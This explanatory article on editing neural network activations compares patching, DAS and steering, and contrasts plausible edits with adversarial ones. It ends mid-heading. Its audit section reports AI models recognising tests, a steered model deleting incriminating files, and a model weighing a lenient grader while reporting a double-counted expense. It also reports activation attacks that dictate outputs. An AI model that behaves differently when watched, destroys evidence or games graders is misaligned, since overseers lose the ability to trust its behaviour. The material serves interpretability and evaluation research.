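# Plausible or adversarial: testing and constraining interventions on neural network activations

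## What it means to edit an activation, and how an edit can mislead

A neural network computes its output in layers. For a given input, each layer transforms a list of numbers into a new list, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. Editing an activation means pausing the computation at one layer, changing some or all of the numbers, and letting the remaining layers compute an output from the changed list. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, make these edits to find out what activations encode. Some language model developers also use them in safety tests before release.

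The later layers will compute an output from any numbers, including ones that no input would produce. So an edit can give the result a researcher expected for reasons that have little to do with how the network normally works.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with a fixed length (896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model). Every layer then computes an update at each token position and adds it to the vector already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and most of the edits discussed below change it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. Below, "activation" means the vector at one layer and one token position.

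A researcher can train a simple classifier on a model's activations and find, say, that they reveal whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. But this information could be a by-product that no later layer uses. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to edit it in the activations and see whether the verb changes too. For this reason, even methods that find features by correlation often end with an edit as the final test, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. One such method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features.

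### Four edits on two numbers

A toy network makes the main kinds of edit easy to compare. Its activation has two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and its task is to choose between "is" and "are". Its output is the log odds of "are" over "is":

$$z = h_1 + 2h_2 - 7.5$$

The network answers "are" when $z$ is positive. Suppose that every activation it computes from a real sentence lies on the circle of radius 5 around the origin. This circle is the toy's activation manifold, the thin and usually curved region that natural activations lie near. On the circle, $z$ never exceeds about 3.7.

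Editing an activation by copying requires two runs. The base run is the one we edit. In this example, its input is a sentence with a singular subject, and it has activation $h_b = (-3, 4)$ and $z = -2.5$. The source run provides the values we copy. Its input is the same sentence with a plural subject, and it has $h_s = (4, 3)$ and $z = 2.5$.

Whole-state patching copies the entire source activation, so the edited activation is $\hat h = h_s$. In the toy, $z$ rises to 2.5, the same value a plural input would give. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this edit as the reference for all others because it involves no training and transfers only what the network computed at that site. In a real model, the site is usually one token position, and later layers still receive the other positions' activations from the base run. Tanyel and Ayvaz give the example of a movie review whose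 base and source versions differ in two words. Patching either word alone at an early layer moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. Each copied vector is natural at its own position, but the combination of activations across positions may not correspond to any sentence.

Subspace patching copies only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions:

$$\hat h = h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

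The columns of $P$ are the chosen directions, which are perpendicular to one another and have length one. Multiplying the difference by $PP^\top$ keeps only the part that lies along them. If the only direction is the first axis, the toy's edited activation has its first number from the source and its second from the base, which gives $(4, 4)$ and $z = 4.5$.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about how the network works, in the form of a small causal model: the subject has a number, and the number fixes the verb. DAS then looks for a change of coordinates $W$ in which some coordinates play the part of that variable. With $D$ a matrix that picks those coordinates out and $I$ the identity matrix, the edit is

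$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big((I - D)\,W h_b + D\,W h_s\big)$$

In words: transform both activations, swap the chosen coordinates, transform back. When $W$ is a rotation this is subspace patching along learned directions, though Grant and colleagues allow any invertible matrix. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\big(c^{(k)} \mid x^{(k)}, \hat h^{(k)}\big)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input of the $k$-th training pair and $c^{(k)}$ is the output that the causal model gives once its variable has taken the new value. Gradient descent adjusts $W$ alone; the network's own weights stay fixed.

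If a rotation's first new axis is the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, the base becomes $(0, 5)$ and the source becomes $(5, 0)$ in the new coordinates. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives $(5, 5)$, and rotating back gives $(1, 7)$, with $z = 7.5$. Training would end up near such a direction, because the loss keeps falling as $z$ rises and no direction in the toy example gives a $z$ above about 7.9.

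Steering needs no source run. The researcher collects activations on two sets of inputs that differ in some property, subtracts one mean from the other, and adds the difference to the activation:

$$\hat h = h_b + \lambda v, \qquad v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

If two plural sentences have activations $(4, 3)$ and $(0, 5)$, and two singular ones have $(-3, 4)$ and $(-4, 3)$, the steering vector is the difference between the two means, $v = (5.5, 0.5)$. Adding $\lambda v$ to the singular activation $(-3, 4)$ gives $(2.5, 4.5)$ at strength $\lambda = 1$ and $(8, 5)$ at $\lambda = 2$. In language models, researchers usually add the vector at every token position, so each new activation depends on earlier context that steering has already altered.

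| Edit | Edited activation | Distance from origin (natural: 5) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | (−3, 4) | 5.0 | −2.5 |
| Whole-state patching | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Subspace patching, first axis | (4, 4) | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| DAS direction | (1, 7) | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Steering, $\lambda = 1$ | (2.5, 4.5) | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Steering, $\lambda = 2$ | (8, 5) | 9.4 | 10.5 |

The usual score for such experiments is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of patched runs in which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. All three patching edits in the table succeed by this measure, since each turns "is" into "are". But IIA depends only on the sign of $z$, so it gives the same score to the whole-state patch, which lands on the circle, and the DAS edit, which lands well outside it and pushes $z$ to twice the largest value that any real sentence could give.

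Copying part of an activation can change the output more than copying all of it. The DAS edit moves $z$ by 10, while copying the whole state moves it by only 5, because the whole state also includes the part of the difference perpendicular to the learned direction, which moves $z$ by −5. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, if we split the difference into perpendicular parts, their separate effects sum to the effect of copying everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the full copy only if the other parts, taken together, push the output back. This happens in real models too. On their movie review, in Qwen2.5-0.5B, editing along a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. A large effect is therefore not, on its own, a sign that the researcher has isolated the concept more cleanly.

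### Two ways for an edit to succeed

A researcher who patches plural number into a singular sentence wants to know what the network would have done had the subject been plural and everything else the same. Interpreting the result this way assumes that the network could produce the edited activation. Grant and colleagues point out that nearly all work of this kind relies on that assumption, often without testing it. They mention published experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as fifteen.

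If the premise holds, the later layers do to the edited activation what they do to natural ones, and the new output is evidence about the network's ordinary workings. An edited activation is plausible when it lies close to one that the network would compute on some input with the changed property. (How close, and which inputs count, are matters on which definitions compete.)

If the premise fails, the expected output can still appear. The edited activation is adversarial when it produces that output by a route the network does not use on natural inputs. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Suppose the toy network had one more unit, which switches on only when $h_2$ exceeds 6 and then adds to the score for "are". On real sentences $h_2$ never exceeds 5, so the unit stays off. At $(1, 7)$ it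 switches on and acts as a hidden pathway to "are". The researcher would see the expected verb and conclude that the network represents number along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, even though some of the effect came from a unit that plays no part in choosing verbs on real sentences.

"Plausible" and "adversarial" aren't quite opposites, because plausibility concerns where the edited activation lies, while whether an edit is adversarial depends on what the later layers do with it. An activation can be far from every natural one and still be harmless, if it differs from a natural one only in ways that the later layers ignore. Even a very small difference from natural activations can make an edit adversarial if it lies along a direction to which the later layers are extremely sensitive. An edit can also land exactly on a natural activation and still not be plausible in the sense needed here, because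 that activation belongs to an input that differs from the base in other respects, such as tense as well as number. Measuring distance alone won't settle whether an edit misleads, and neither will checking the output.

### An audit that depends on an edit

The result of an edit matters more in safety testing than in a toy sentence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report released with that language model, includes white-box tests (tests with access to a model's internals). Anthropic's staff had already tested the model on 100 synthetic honeypots, scenarios that offer it a chance to do something wrong to its own advantage, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model took a misaligned action in none of them, but in more than 80% of its responses it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The result therefore left open whether the model would have behaved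 as well if it had not recognised a test.

To find out, Anthropic steered the model away from recognizing that it was being tested. The team used fourteen directions that seemed to represent this recognition: ten SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four difference vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and the other calling it real. They steered against each direction separately, at every token position. Every direction reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most, though most rates were between 1% and 5% or at zero. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a rate of about 11% without steering.

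The effect depended heavily on the scenario. Misaligned actions rose from zero to one or a few cases on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero throughout on a set about financial crime.

Anthropic tested whether any sufficiently strong steering makes the model misbehave. Steering along ten randomly chosen SAE features, with vectors of the same length as those for the ten selected features, produced no misaligned actions, which shows that the direction of steering matters. However, Anthropic did not standardise the lengths of the four prompt-pair vectors, so the random features are not a matched comparison for those. More importantly, controlling for the size of an edit does not establish that the model would compute the steered activation in a scenario it took to be real. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by ad hoc tuning for the largest visible effect without serious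 degradation, and used a classifier to filter out garbled transcripts. It acknowledges in the card that more systematic methods are needed.

In one transcript, with a prompt-pair vector for testing suppressed, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files. It wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which the card describes as unusual compared with the unsteered model's misbehaviour in such scenarios. According to the card, steering may have put the model into a mode in which it takes whatever actions are available, or it may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

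Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the same kind of test on an early version of that model. The team used three vectors (for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed) and built control vectors the same way from innocuous sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They set the strength at a tenth of the average activation length in the model's middle layer, roughly the highest they could use before odd outputs became noticeable. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly through cooperation with human misuse, and stayed below the unsteered rates of two earlier models. The controls are better matched than in the earlier test, and the strength is easier to interpret. It is still unclear whether the steered activations resemble natural ones, because an activation can be unnatural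 well before the text it produces becomes strange.

If the models never produce the steered activations in these audits on their own, the 8–9% would measure how the model behaves when combined with a particular vector, whereas the developer wants to know how often it would misbehave in a situation that gave no sign of being a test. The true rate could be lower, if steering mostly impaired the reasoning that normally leads the model to refuse. It could also be higher, if a model that believed the scenario was real would behave in ways that subtracting a vector fails to reproduce. Anthropic counts the uneven effect across scenarios, including the unchanged zero on financial crime, as a sign that the model is fairly well aligned, but a zero measured under these conditions would offer little reassurance about how the model behaves without steering.

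In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under realistic assumptions, a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt can produce. They mention the Sonnet 4.5 result among the findings that motivate their work. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them has almost no chance of landing exactly on another. They conclude that success at steering a model is not evidence that someone could get the same behaviour by prompting. That is a fair warning, but the theorem only rules out exact equality. A steered activation could still be very close to a natural one, and the later layers might treat the two alike. Interpreting the audits therefore requires measuring how far the steered activations are from natural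 ones and what effect that distance has.

Anthropic collected one piece of evidence without editing any activations. The team sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and checked whether four of the SAE features, at their natural values, predicted which responses were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment better than chance, though weakly. This supports the view that the features play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't show that their effect there is as large as it is under steering.

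Reading activations without changing them avoids the problem of unnatural states. The white-box analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does this with a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. In one expense-auditing task whose prompt mentioned no grader, the descriptions included the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient" at the point where the model was deciding how to report a receipt it had counted twice. But the description doesn't establish that a representation of a grader caused the model to report the total as it did. Finding that out would require editing the activations.

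## Why the smallest edit that changes an output can be adversarial

Researchers encountered this problem in edits to inputs before they encountered it in edits to activations. Suppose a bank's classifier rejects a loan application. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to approval, such as a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives this example and compares it with another change that also secures the loan, in which the applicant claims to have two more pets than she has. Both changes flip the decision, but she can learn what would make her a better borrower only from the first, because the second exploits a quirk of the classifier.

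### Nearly the same optimisation

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed finding counterfactual explanations by optimisation. Given a classifier $f$, an original input $x$ and a desired output $y_{des}$, their method looks for the new input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'), y_{des}\big)$$

The first term keeps $x'$ close to the original. The second penalises outputs far from the desired one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An attacker who wants the classifier to make a mistake can use the same formula, with the mistaken answer as $y_{des}$. The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in the same year minimises

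$$d(x, x') + c\,\ell(x')$$

where $\ell(x')$ is zero or less exactly when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Wachter and colleagues noticed the resemblance themselves. As Freiesleben reports, they described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

The overlap is easiest to see with a linear score, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. Let $s$ be the target score, $m = s - f(x)$ the gap still to close, and $\delta = x' - x$ the edit. With squared distances, the problem is to minimise $\|\delta\|^2 + \lambda(w^\top\delta - m)^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives

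$$\delta = \frac{\lambda m}{1 + \lambda\|w\|^2}\,w \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\,w \quad \text{as } \lambda \to \infty$$

The limit is the shortest step that reaches the target score. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips a decision, takes the step $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|^2$. With the target at the decision boundary, $s = 0$, the two steps are identical. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, work out this correspondence for DeepFool and for the Carlini–Wagner attack. They also bound the distance between the solutions when the settings differ, and the bound tightens as the original input gets closer to the target score. (They give a particular finite weight at which the solutions coincide, but that value results from a factor dropped in their algebra. The match with DeepFool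 holds only in the limit.)

The smallest edit can be adversarial because its direction depends only on $w$, not on where real inputs lie. In the toy network of the previous section, $w = (1, 2)$ and the singular activation $(-3, 4)$ has $z = -2.5$. The shortest edit that brings $z$ to zero adds $(0.5, 1)$, giving $(-2.5, 5)$. This point is 5.6 from the origin, while natural activations lie on a circle of radius 5. Copying the entire plural activation keeps the result on the circle but moves the activation more than six times as far.

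More dimensions make the problem worse. If an editor changes each of $n$ numbers by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that raises a linear score with weights $w_i$, the score rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. This sum can grow with $n$ even though no number changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on three real datasets. The classifiers predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (the Adult dataset, with 48,842 people), whether a court should release a defendant on bail (COMPAS, 10,000 people) and whether an applicant qualifies for credit (German Credit, 1,000 applications). For each case, they measured how well two methods agreed in their ranking of the features by the change made to each. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are the averages for their small neural networks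 on two of the datasets:

| Adversarial attack | Dataset | Agreement with Wachter's method | Agreement with latent-space search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | COMPAS | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| DeepFool | COMPAS | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Natural adversarial examples | COMPAS | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Adult | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | Adult | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Natural adversarial examples | Adult | 0.74 | 0.98 |

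Latent-space search and natural adversarial examples both look for edits through a generative model, and Pawelczyk and colleagues gave them the same encoder and decoder, which partly explains their near-perfect agreement. The agreement between Wachter's method and the two gradient attacks is more informative, since those methods share only the classifier. However, the comparison let every feature change, whereas a practical counterfactual method would usually hold some features fixed, such as age. The results show that explanation methods and attacks compute much the same edits on data of this kind, but the comparison didn't check whether the classifier's new decisions were wrong, so it leaves open how many of those edits mislead.

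### What separates an explanation from an attack

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ, even though the same optimisation can produce both. If a classifier of handwritten digits were perfect, an image of a 3 would still have a nearest image that the classifier labels differently, perhaps a 9 that looks rather like a 3. That image would be a counterfactual, but there would be no adversarial examples, because the classifier would never be wrong.

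From this Freiesleben draws two definitions:

$$c \text{ is a counterfactual to } x:\quad c \in \arg\min_{x'} d(x', x) \;\text{ subject to } f(x') \neq f(x)$$

$$a \text{ is adversarial to } x:\quad d(a, x) < \varepsilon,\quad f(a) \neq f(x),\quad f(a) \neq y_{true}(a)$$

Here $y_{true}(a)$ is the correct label for $a$. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, but it may or may not be misclassified. An adversarial input has to be misclassified and only has to be close enough to the original for the attacker's purpose.

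Other researchers had distinguished counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by criteria such as the user's aims, the choice of distance measure, or whether the features mean anything to a person. Freiesleben finds that none of these is enough to define the difference. Attackers may also want realistic inputs, and someone may ask for a counterfactual explanation to learn how to deceive the system.

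The closeness requirement matters because an explanation should include only changes that were needed. If a rejected applicant saw a successful version of her application that made the needed changes but also changed her gender, she would conclude that gender counted against her, even if it had no effect on the decision. Similarly, when editing activations, whole-state patching doesn't reveal which difference between the two runs mattered. A minimal edit is more specific, but it is less constrained to stay near natural activations.

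The shared objective doesn't require misclassification, yet it tends to produce sensible advice for loans and adversarial examples for images. On Freiesleben's account, the training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images from different classes lie far apart in it. A search for the nearest input with another label will therefore probably stop in a region the classifier never learned about, where its answers are unreliable. Loan data has fewer features, with simpler dependencies between them. Researchers also tend to use distances that favour changing only a few features, which leaves more of those dependencies intact.

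Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. In Freiesleben's account of the debate, Szegedy and colleagues argued that they lie in low-probability pockets of the data, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the near-linear behaviour of networks, and Tanay and Griffin attributed them to tilted decision boundaries just outside the data. Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that adversarial examples exploit features that predict the label but that people don't use. If they are right, an edit that looks strange to a human may reveal a feature the classifier normally relies on, so looking strange is poor evidence that the edit works by an unnatural route.

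Freiesleben acknowledges that this definition is hard to apply because true labels are expensive to obtain and often unknown, and suggests replacing them with causal knowledge. An adversarial edit would then be a small change to causally irrelevant features (such as the number of pets) that alters the decision. Activations are harder to label than images, because a person can see that an edited image still shows a 3 but can't tell by looking at 896 numbers whether they represent a plural subject. A researcher who edits activations therefore needs some substitute for the true label to define "misclassified".

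### Keeping the edit realistic

The obvious remedy is to require that the edited input resemble real ones. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, write this requirement as a constraint on density:

$$\min_{x'}\; \theta(x', x) \quad \text{subject to}\quad h(x') = y^c,\quad \hat p_{y^c}(x') \geq \delta$$

In their notation, $\theta$ is the distance, $h$ is the classifier and $y^c$ is the requested class. The function $\hat p_{y^c}$ estimates the density of that class's training examples near a point, and $\delta$ here is the lowest density that counts as plausible. An image that the classifier labels 5 now qualifies only if real 5s are reasonably common near it.

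A density estimate usually makes such a problem hard to solve. Artelt and Hammer fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of $k$ bell-shaped clusters, and replace the sum with its largest term. This never overstates the mixture's density and understates it by at most a factor of $k$. For a cluster with mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$, the constraint then becomes

$$(x' - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1}(x' - \mu_j) + c_j \leq -2\log\delta$$

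where $c_j$ collects terms that don't depend on $x'$. The permitted region is a solid ellipsoid around the cluster's centre. The method solves the problem once for each cluster and keeps the solution closest to the original. For linear classifiers, decision trees and several other standard models, each of these problems is convex, so a solver can find the best answer efficiently.

Artelt and Hammer tested the method on five small datasets, with the threshold set at the median density of the training examples in the target class. Density rose in every case, but so did the distance from the original. With softmax regression (a linear classifier) on handwritten digits, the median log-density rose from −164 to −112 and the median distance from 37 to 110. With a decision tree on breast cancer data, the closest counterfactual was only 0.01 from the original, just enough to cross one of the tree's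 thresholds, and the density constraint raised this distance to 22. The gain in density was sometimes small. With softmax regression on house prices, the log-density improved only from −39.5 to −38.1, though the distance nearly doubled.

Most of the unconstrained edits to digit images still looked like the original digit, whereas most of the constrained ones looked like the requested digit. The authors judged this by eye and ran no study with human judges. They also compressed the digits to 40 dimensions first and left density estimation for high-dimensional data to future work, which is a serious gap for applying the method to activations with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

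A later variant builds the new input from a set of prototypes. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, prove that the result is plausible if every weighted average of the prototypes is plausible. This condition can easily fail on a curved manifold. The midpoint between the toy network's singular activation $(-3, 4)$ and its plural one $(4, 3)$ is $(0.5, 3.5)$, which is about 3.5 from the origin and well inside the circle.

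Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. If it has trained only on real inputs, it should rebuild unrealistic ones badly. Artelt and Hammer describe their method as adding two distances to the original objective. With squared distances, $E$ for the encoder, $D$ for the decoder and $\bar e_{y^c}$ for the average encoding of training examples in the requested class, the added terms are

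$$\gamma\,\|x' - D(E(x'))\|^2 + \beta\,\|E(x') - \bar e_{y^c}\|^2$$

The first penalises inputs that the autoencoder can't rebuild. The second pulls the search towards the requested class, mainly to speed it up. Freiesleben reproduces some of the resulting digits, and the changes are recognisable strokes, such as the lower-left line that distinguishes a 6 from a 5.

Unlike the density constraint, these penalties don't enforce a fixed limit. The optimisation can still produce a poor reconstruction if the other terms improve enough, so the result depends on how the penalties are weighted. Artelt and Hammer add that a good autoencoder is hard to train on little data and makes the optimisation highly non-convex. A low reconstruction error also doesn't prove that an input is natural. A linear autoencoder with two hidden units could perfectly reconstruct every point in the toy network's plane,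 including those far from the circle.

The remaining approach makes the edit inside a generative model. An encoder $I$ maps the input to a short list of latent numbers, the search changes those numbers, and a generator $G$ turns them back into an input. In the method known as C-CHVAE, when no features are held fixed, the objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to}\quad h\big(G(I(x) + \delta)\big) \neq h(x)$$

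The algorithm samples latent points within a small radius of the original and widens the radius until one changes the classifier's decision. It needs no realism penalty, because the generator produces every candidate, and it doesn't need the classifier's gradients. But the edited inputs are only as realistic as the generator's outputs, and "smallest" now means smallest in the generator's latent space.

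### An edit can stay on the manifold and still exploit an error

Zhengli Zhao, Dheeru Dua and Sameer Singh had used almost the same search to attack classifiers. Their natural adversarial examples solve

$$\min_{\tilde z}\; \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to}\quad h(G(\tilde z)) \neq h(x)$$

Writing $\tilde z = I(x) + \delta$ turns this into the C-CHVAE objective. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if no features are held fixed and both use the same encoder and generator. Under these conditions, a method designed to produce realistic explanations also produces realistic attacks.

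This is possible because classifiers also make mistakes on realistic inputs. An on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary generalisation error that someone has searched for. Suppose that the sentence beginning "The list of names" gives the toy network the activation $(-1.4, 4.8)$. This point is 5 from the origin, so it lies on the circle, and it has $z = 0.7$. The network therefore outputs "are", although the subject, "list", is singular. An edit from $(-3, 4)$ to this point would be small, flip the verb, and pass any test of whether the activation is natural, but a researcher would be wrong to interpret it as a change from singular to plural.

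The edit reveals a mistake that the network makes on real sentences. That may be worth knowing, and retraining on such cases should improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it isn't what the researcher set out to establish. Keeping the edited activations on the manifold rules out errors that arise only in unfamiliar regions, but excluding errors like this one requires an edit that is plausible in the sense defined earlier.

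### A realistic prior can hide the model

The density constraint has a further side effect, which follows from two of Artelt and Hammer's own theorems. If a classifier makes no errors on the data distribution, any sufficiently dense point of the requested class already receives the requested label. The condition $h(x') = y^c$ is then redundant, and the problem reduces to

$$\min_{x'}\; \theta(x', x) \quad \text{subject to}\quad p(x', y^c) \geq \delta$$

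where $p$ is the true density. The classifier has dropped out. Their second theorem needs much less. It is enough that the classifier is right about the original input and about the nearest sufficiently dense point of each other class. Any two classifiers that satisfy this have the same plausible counterfactuals for that input.

Artelt and Hammer present this as convenient because it lets them skip a constraint. Their digit experiment appears to illustrate it. The softmax regression and the decision tree produced different edited images without the density constraint, but almost the same images with it.

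That convergence is a problem for someone trying to understand a particular model, because an explanation shared by two different models can't show where they differ. Suppose one digit classifier responds only to pen strokes and another also responds to a single pixel in the corner. Unconstrained search would probably find the corner pixel in the second classifier, and the result would look adversarial while exposing a real defect. With a strict density constraint, both classifiers could yield the same realistic digit. That realism would come from the separately trained density estimate, so it would not be evidence that either classifier had learned what digits look like.

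This objection applies to any separately trained prior (a model of what realistic examples look like), including an autoencoder or a generator. It is weaker against a density estimate fitted to activations, because the network being studied produced those activations. But a generative model that pulls edited activations back towards natural ones could still cause the change in output itself. If it tended to turn damaged activations into typical plural ones, the verb would change even when the researcher's chosen direction had little to do with grammatical number. Running random edits of equal size through the same generative model would help to detect this.

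A researcher could derive the constraint from the model itself instead of using an external prior. The plausibility of the edits would then be limited by how well the model has learned the data, so edits for a poor model might look odd. That oddness would be useful information about the model, and a strong external prior would remove it.

### How much an activation edit can dictate

This matters more because activations are easy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) measured how many output tokens someone can dictate by changing the activations at a few token positions, and found that the number grows roughly in proportion to the positions changed. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, changing one position made half of the tokens come out as intended when the target sequence was about 124 tokens long. That length rose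 to about 262 tokens with two positions, 511 with four and 910 with eight. The target sequences were random tokens, so the model had no prior tendency to produce them.

Control per position depended more on the number of dimensions in the activation vector than on the number of parameters. Across five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, controlling one output token took between 15 and 24 dimensions of an activation. Microsoft's Phi-1 was the most resistant of the eight models tested, needing 48 dimensions per output token.

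Edits restricted to real tokens give far less control over the output than edits to activations. In the 70-million-parameter model, forcing one output token took about eight input token replacements, while changing the activations at a single position forced about 24 output tokens. The token search may have missed better combinations, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of roughly two hundredfold. Fort edited the activations just after the model turns tokens into vectors, where the only natural activations are the vectors of actual tokens. Much of the extra control must therefore come from vectors that no token produces.

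In these results, a "small" edit is one that changes activations at few positions. The experiments had no stated limit on how far each activation could move, so they don't show that a slight change to each activation has this effect. The detailed measurements also don't cover deeper layers, where most interpretability experiments make their edits, or models larger than 2.8 billion parameters.

Still, Fort's results suggest that an expected output proves little. By Fort's accounting, controlling one bit of output takes 15 to 49 bits of input, depending on the model. A choice between "is" and "are" is one bit. If the same rate held for a target this small, which Fort did not test, the equivalent of one to three of the 16-bit numbers in an activation could control it, out of the 512 to 2,560 that these models have at each position.

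DAS also optimises its edits, but it has much less freedom than this, because one subspace has to work for many pairs of inputs and the inserted values come from real source runs. Even so, an edit that works across several inputs can still be adversarial. Fort also looked for single changes that worked in several contexts at once, with a different random target for each. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one fixed change at one position could control about 17 tokens in each of eight contexts. The total was about the same as for a single context, so requiring the change to work in more contexts reduced its control over each one but not its control overall. The change had been optimised for those eight contexts, and success on inputs not used in the optimisation would be better evidence. But a direction that exploits the same flaw in every new sentence could still pass a test that checks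 only for the right verb.

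## Choosing a standard of plausibility

A better test would check the edited activation as well as the verb. This requires a criterion for which activations count as plausible. At least five such criteria are in use, and an edit can meet one but fail another.

| Standard | What it requires of the edited activation $\hat h$ |
|---|---|
| Likely among all natural activations | $p(\hat h) \geq \delta$ |
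| Likely within the intended class $c$ | $p(\hat h \mid c) \geq \delta$ |
| Likely in its context | $p(\hat h \mid \text{activations at other positions and layers}) \geq \delta$ |
| Reachable | $\hat h$ equals the activation that some prompt produces |
| Natural output | the model gives a similar output distribution without any edit |

Here $p$ is the density of natural activations and $\delta$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. The rows are ordered roughly from weak to strict, except for the last, which concerns the output instead of the activation.

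### What each standard lets through

The toy network's DAS edit, at $(1, 7)$, fails even the weakest standard because no natural activation lies near it. The activation for "The list of names", at $(-1.4, 4.8)$, passes that standard because a real sentence produces it. But it fails the class standard as the result of an edit meant to make the subject plural, if plural subjects rarely produce activations near it.

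Grant and colleagues define a separate region for each class when they prove that copying single coordinates can produce unnatural activations. In their simplest case, the region is a disc of radius $r$. If two members of a class lie at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ relative to its centre, copying the first member's first coordinate into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc at about $1.4r$ from the centre. If another class occupies that spot, the edited activation is still likely among all natural activations, but it no longer belongs to the original class.

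An activation can belong to the right class and still be inconsistent with the activations around it. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "This key" and replaces the activation at the last position with the one from "These keys". The new activation was computed after "These" but now follows "This". Even the input "This keys" would not produce it, because the activation at "keys" would then reflect "This". An edit can also be inconsistent with what earlier layers have done. By the layer at which a researcher edits a noun, attention may already have copied its singular number to later positions, which the edit leaves unchanged.

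Steering at every position has a similar problem. It ordinarily adds the same vector everywhere, so each steered activation might look normal on its own while the pattern across the response doesn't. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's activations on the same response with and without an instruction in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic shifted the activations strongly at some positions and barely at others, and other instructions and models showed the same pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small modules that set the steering strength separately for each token, and these steered better than constant vectors. This is only indirect evidence for the context standard, because for some attributes they got better control when they stopped requiring the modules to imitate the activations produced by prompting. The standard is also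 hard to apply, because current generative models of activations mostly handle one token at a time.

An activation that is likely in its context may still be unreachable, meaning that no prompt produces it. Real sentences produce only scattered points on the toy network's circle, so an edit that lands in a gap between two of them could meet every density standard and still be unreachable. Reachability is looser than the density standards in another respect, because a prompt can be any string of tokens, including gibberish, and some reachable activations are very unlikely on ordinary text.

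If every activation in an edited run matches those of a single prompt, the output matches too, but copying one reachable activation into a different run may give an output distribution that no prompt gives. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) judge edits by their outputs. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, it puts most of the probability on one day and most of the rest on neighbouring days. Moving activations in a straight line from one day's average to another's made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. These outputs fail the standard because they don't follow the model's usual pattern. Passing is weak evidence that the computation was ordinary, since an edit that works through a hidden pathway can also give a normal-looking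 distribution.

### Why steering almost never lands on a prompt's activation

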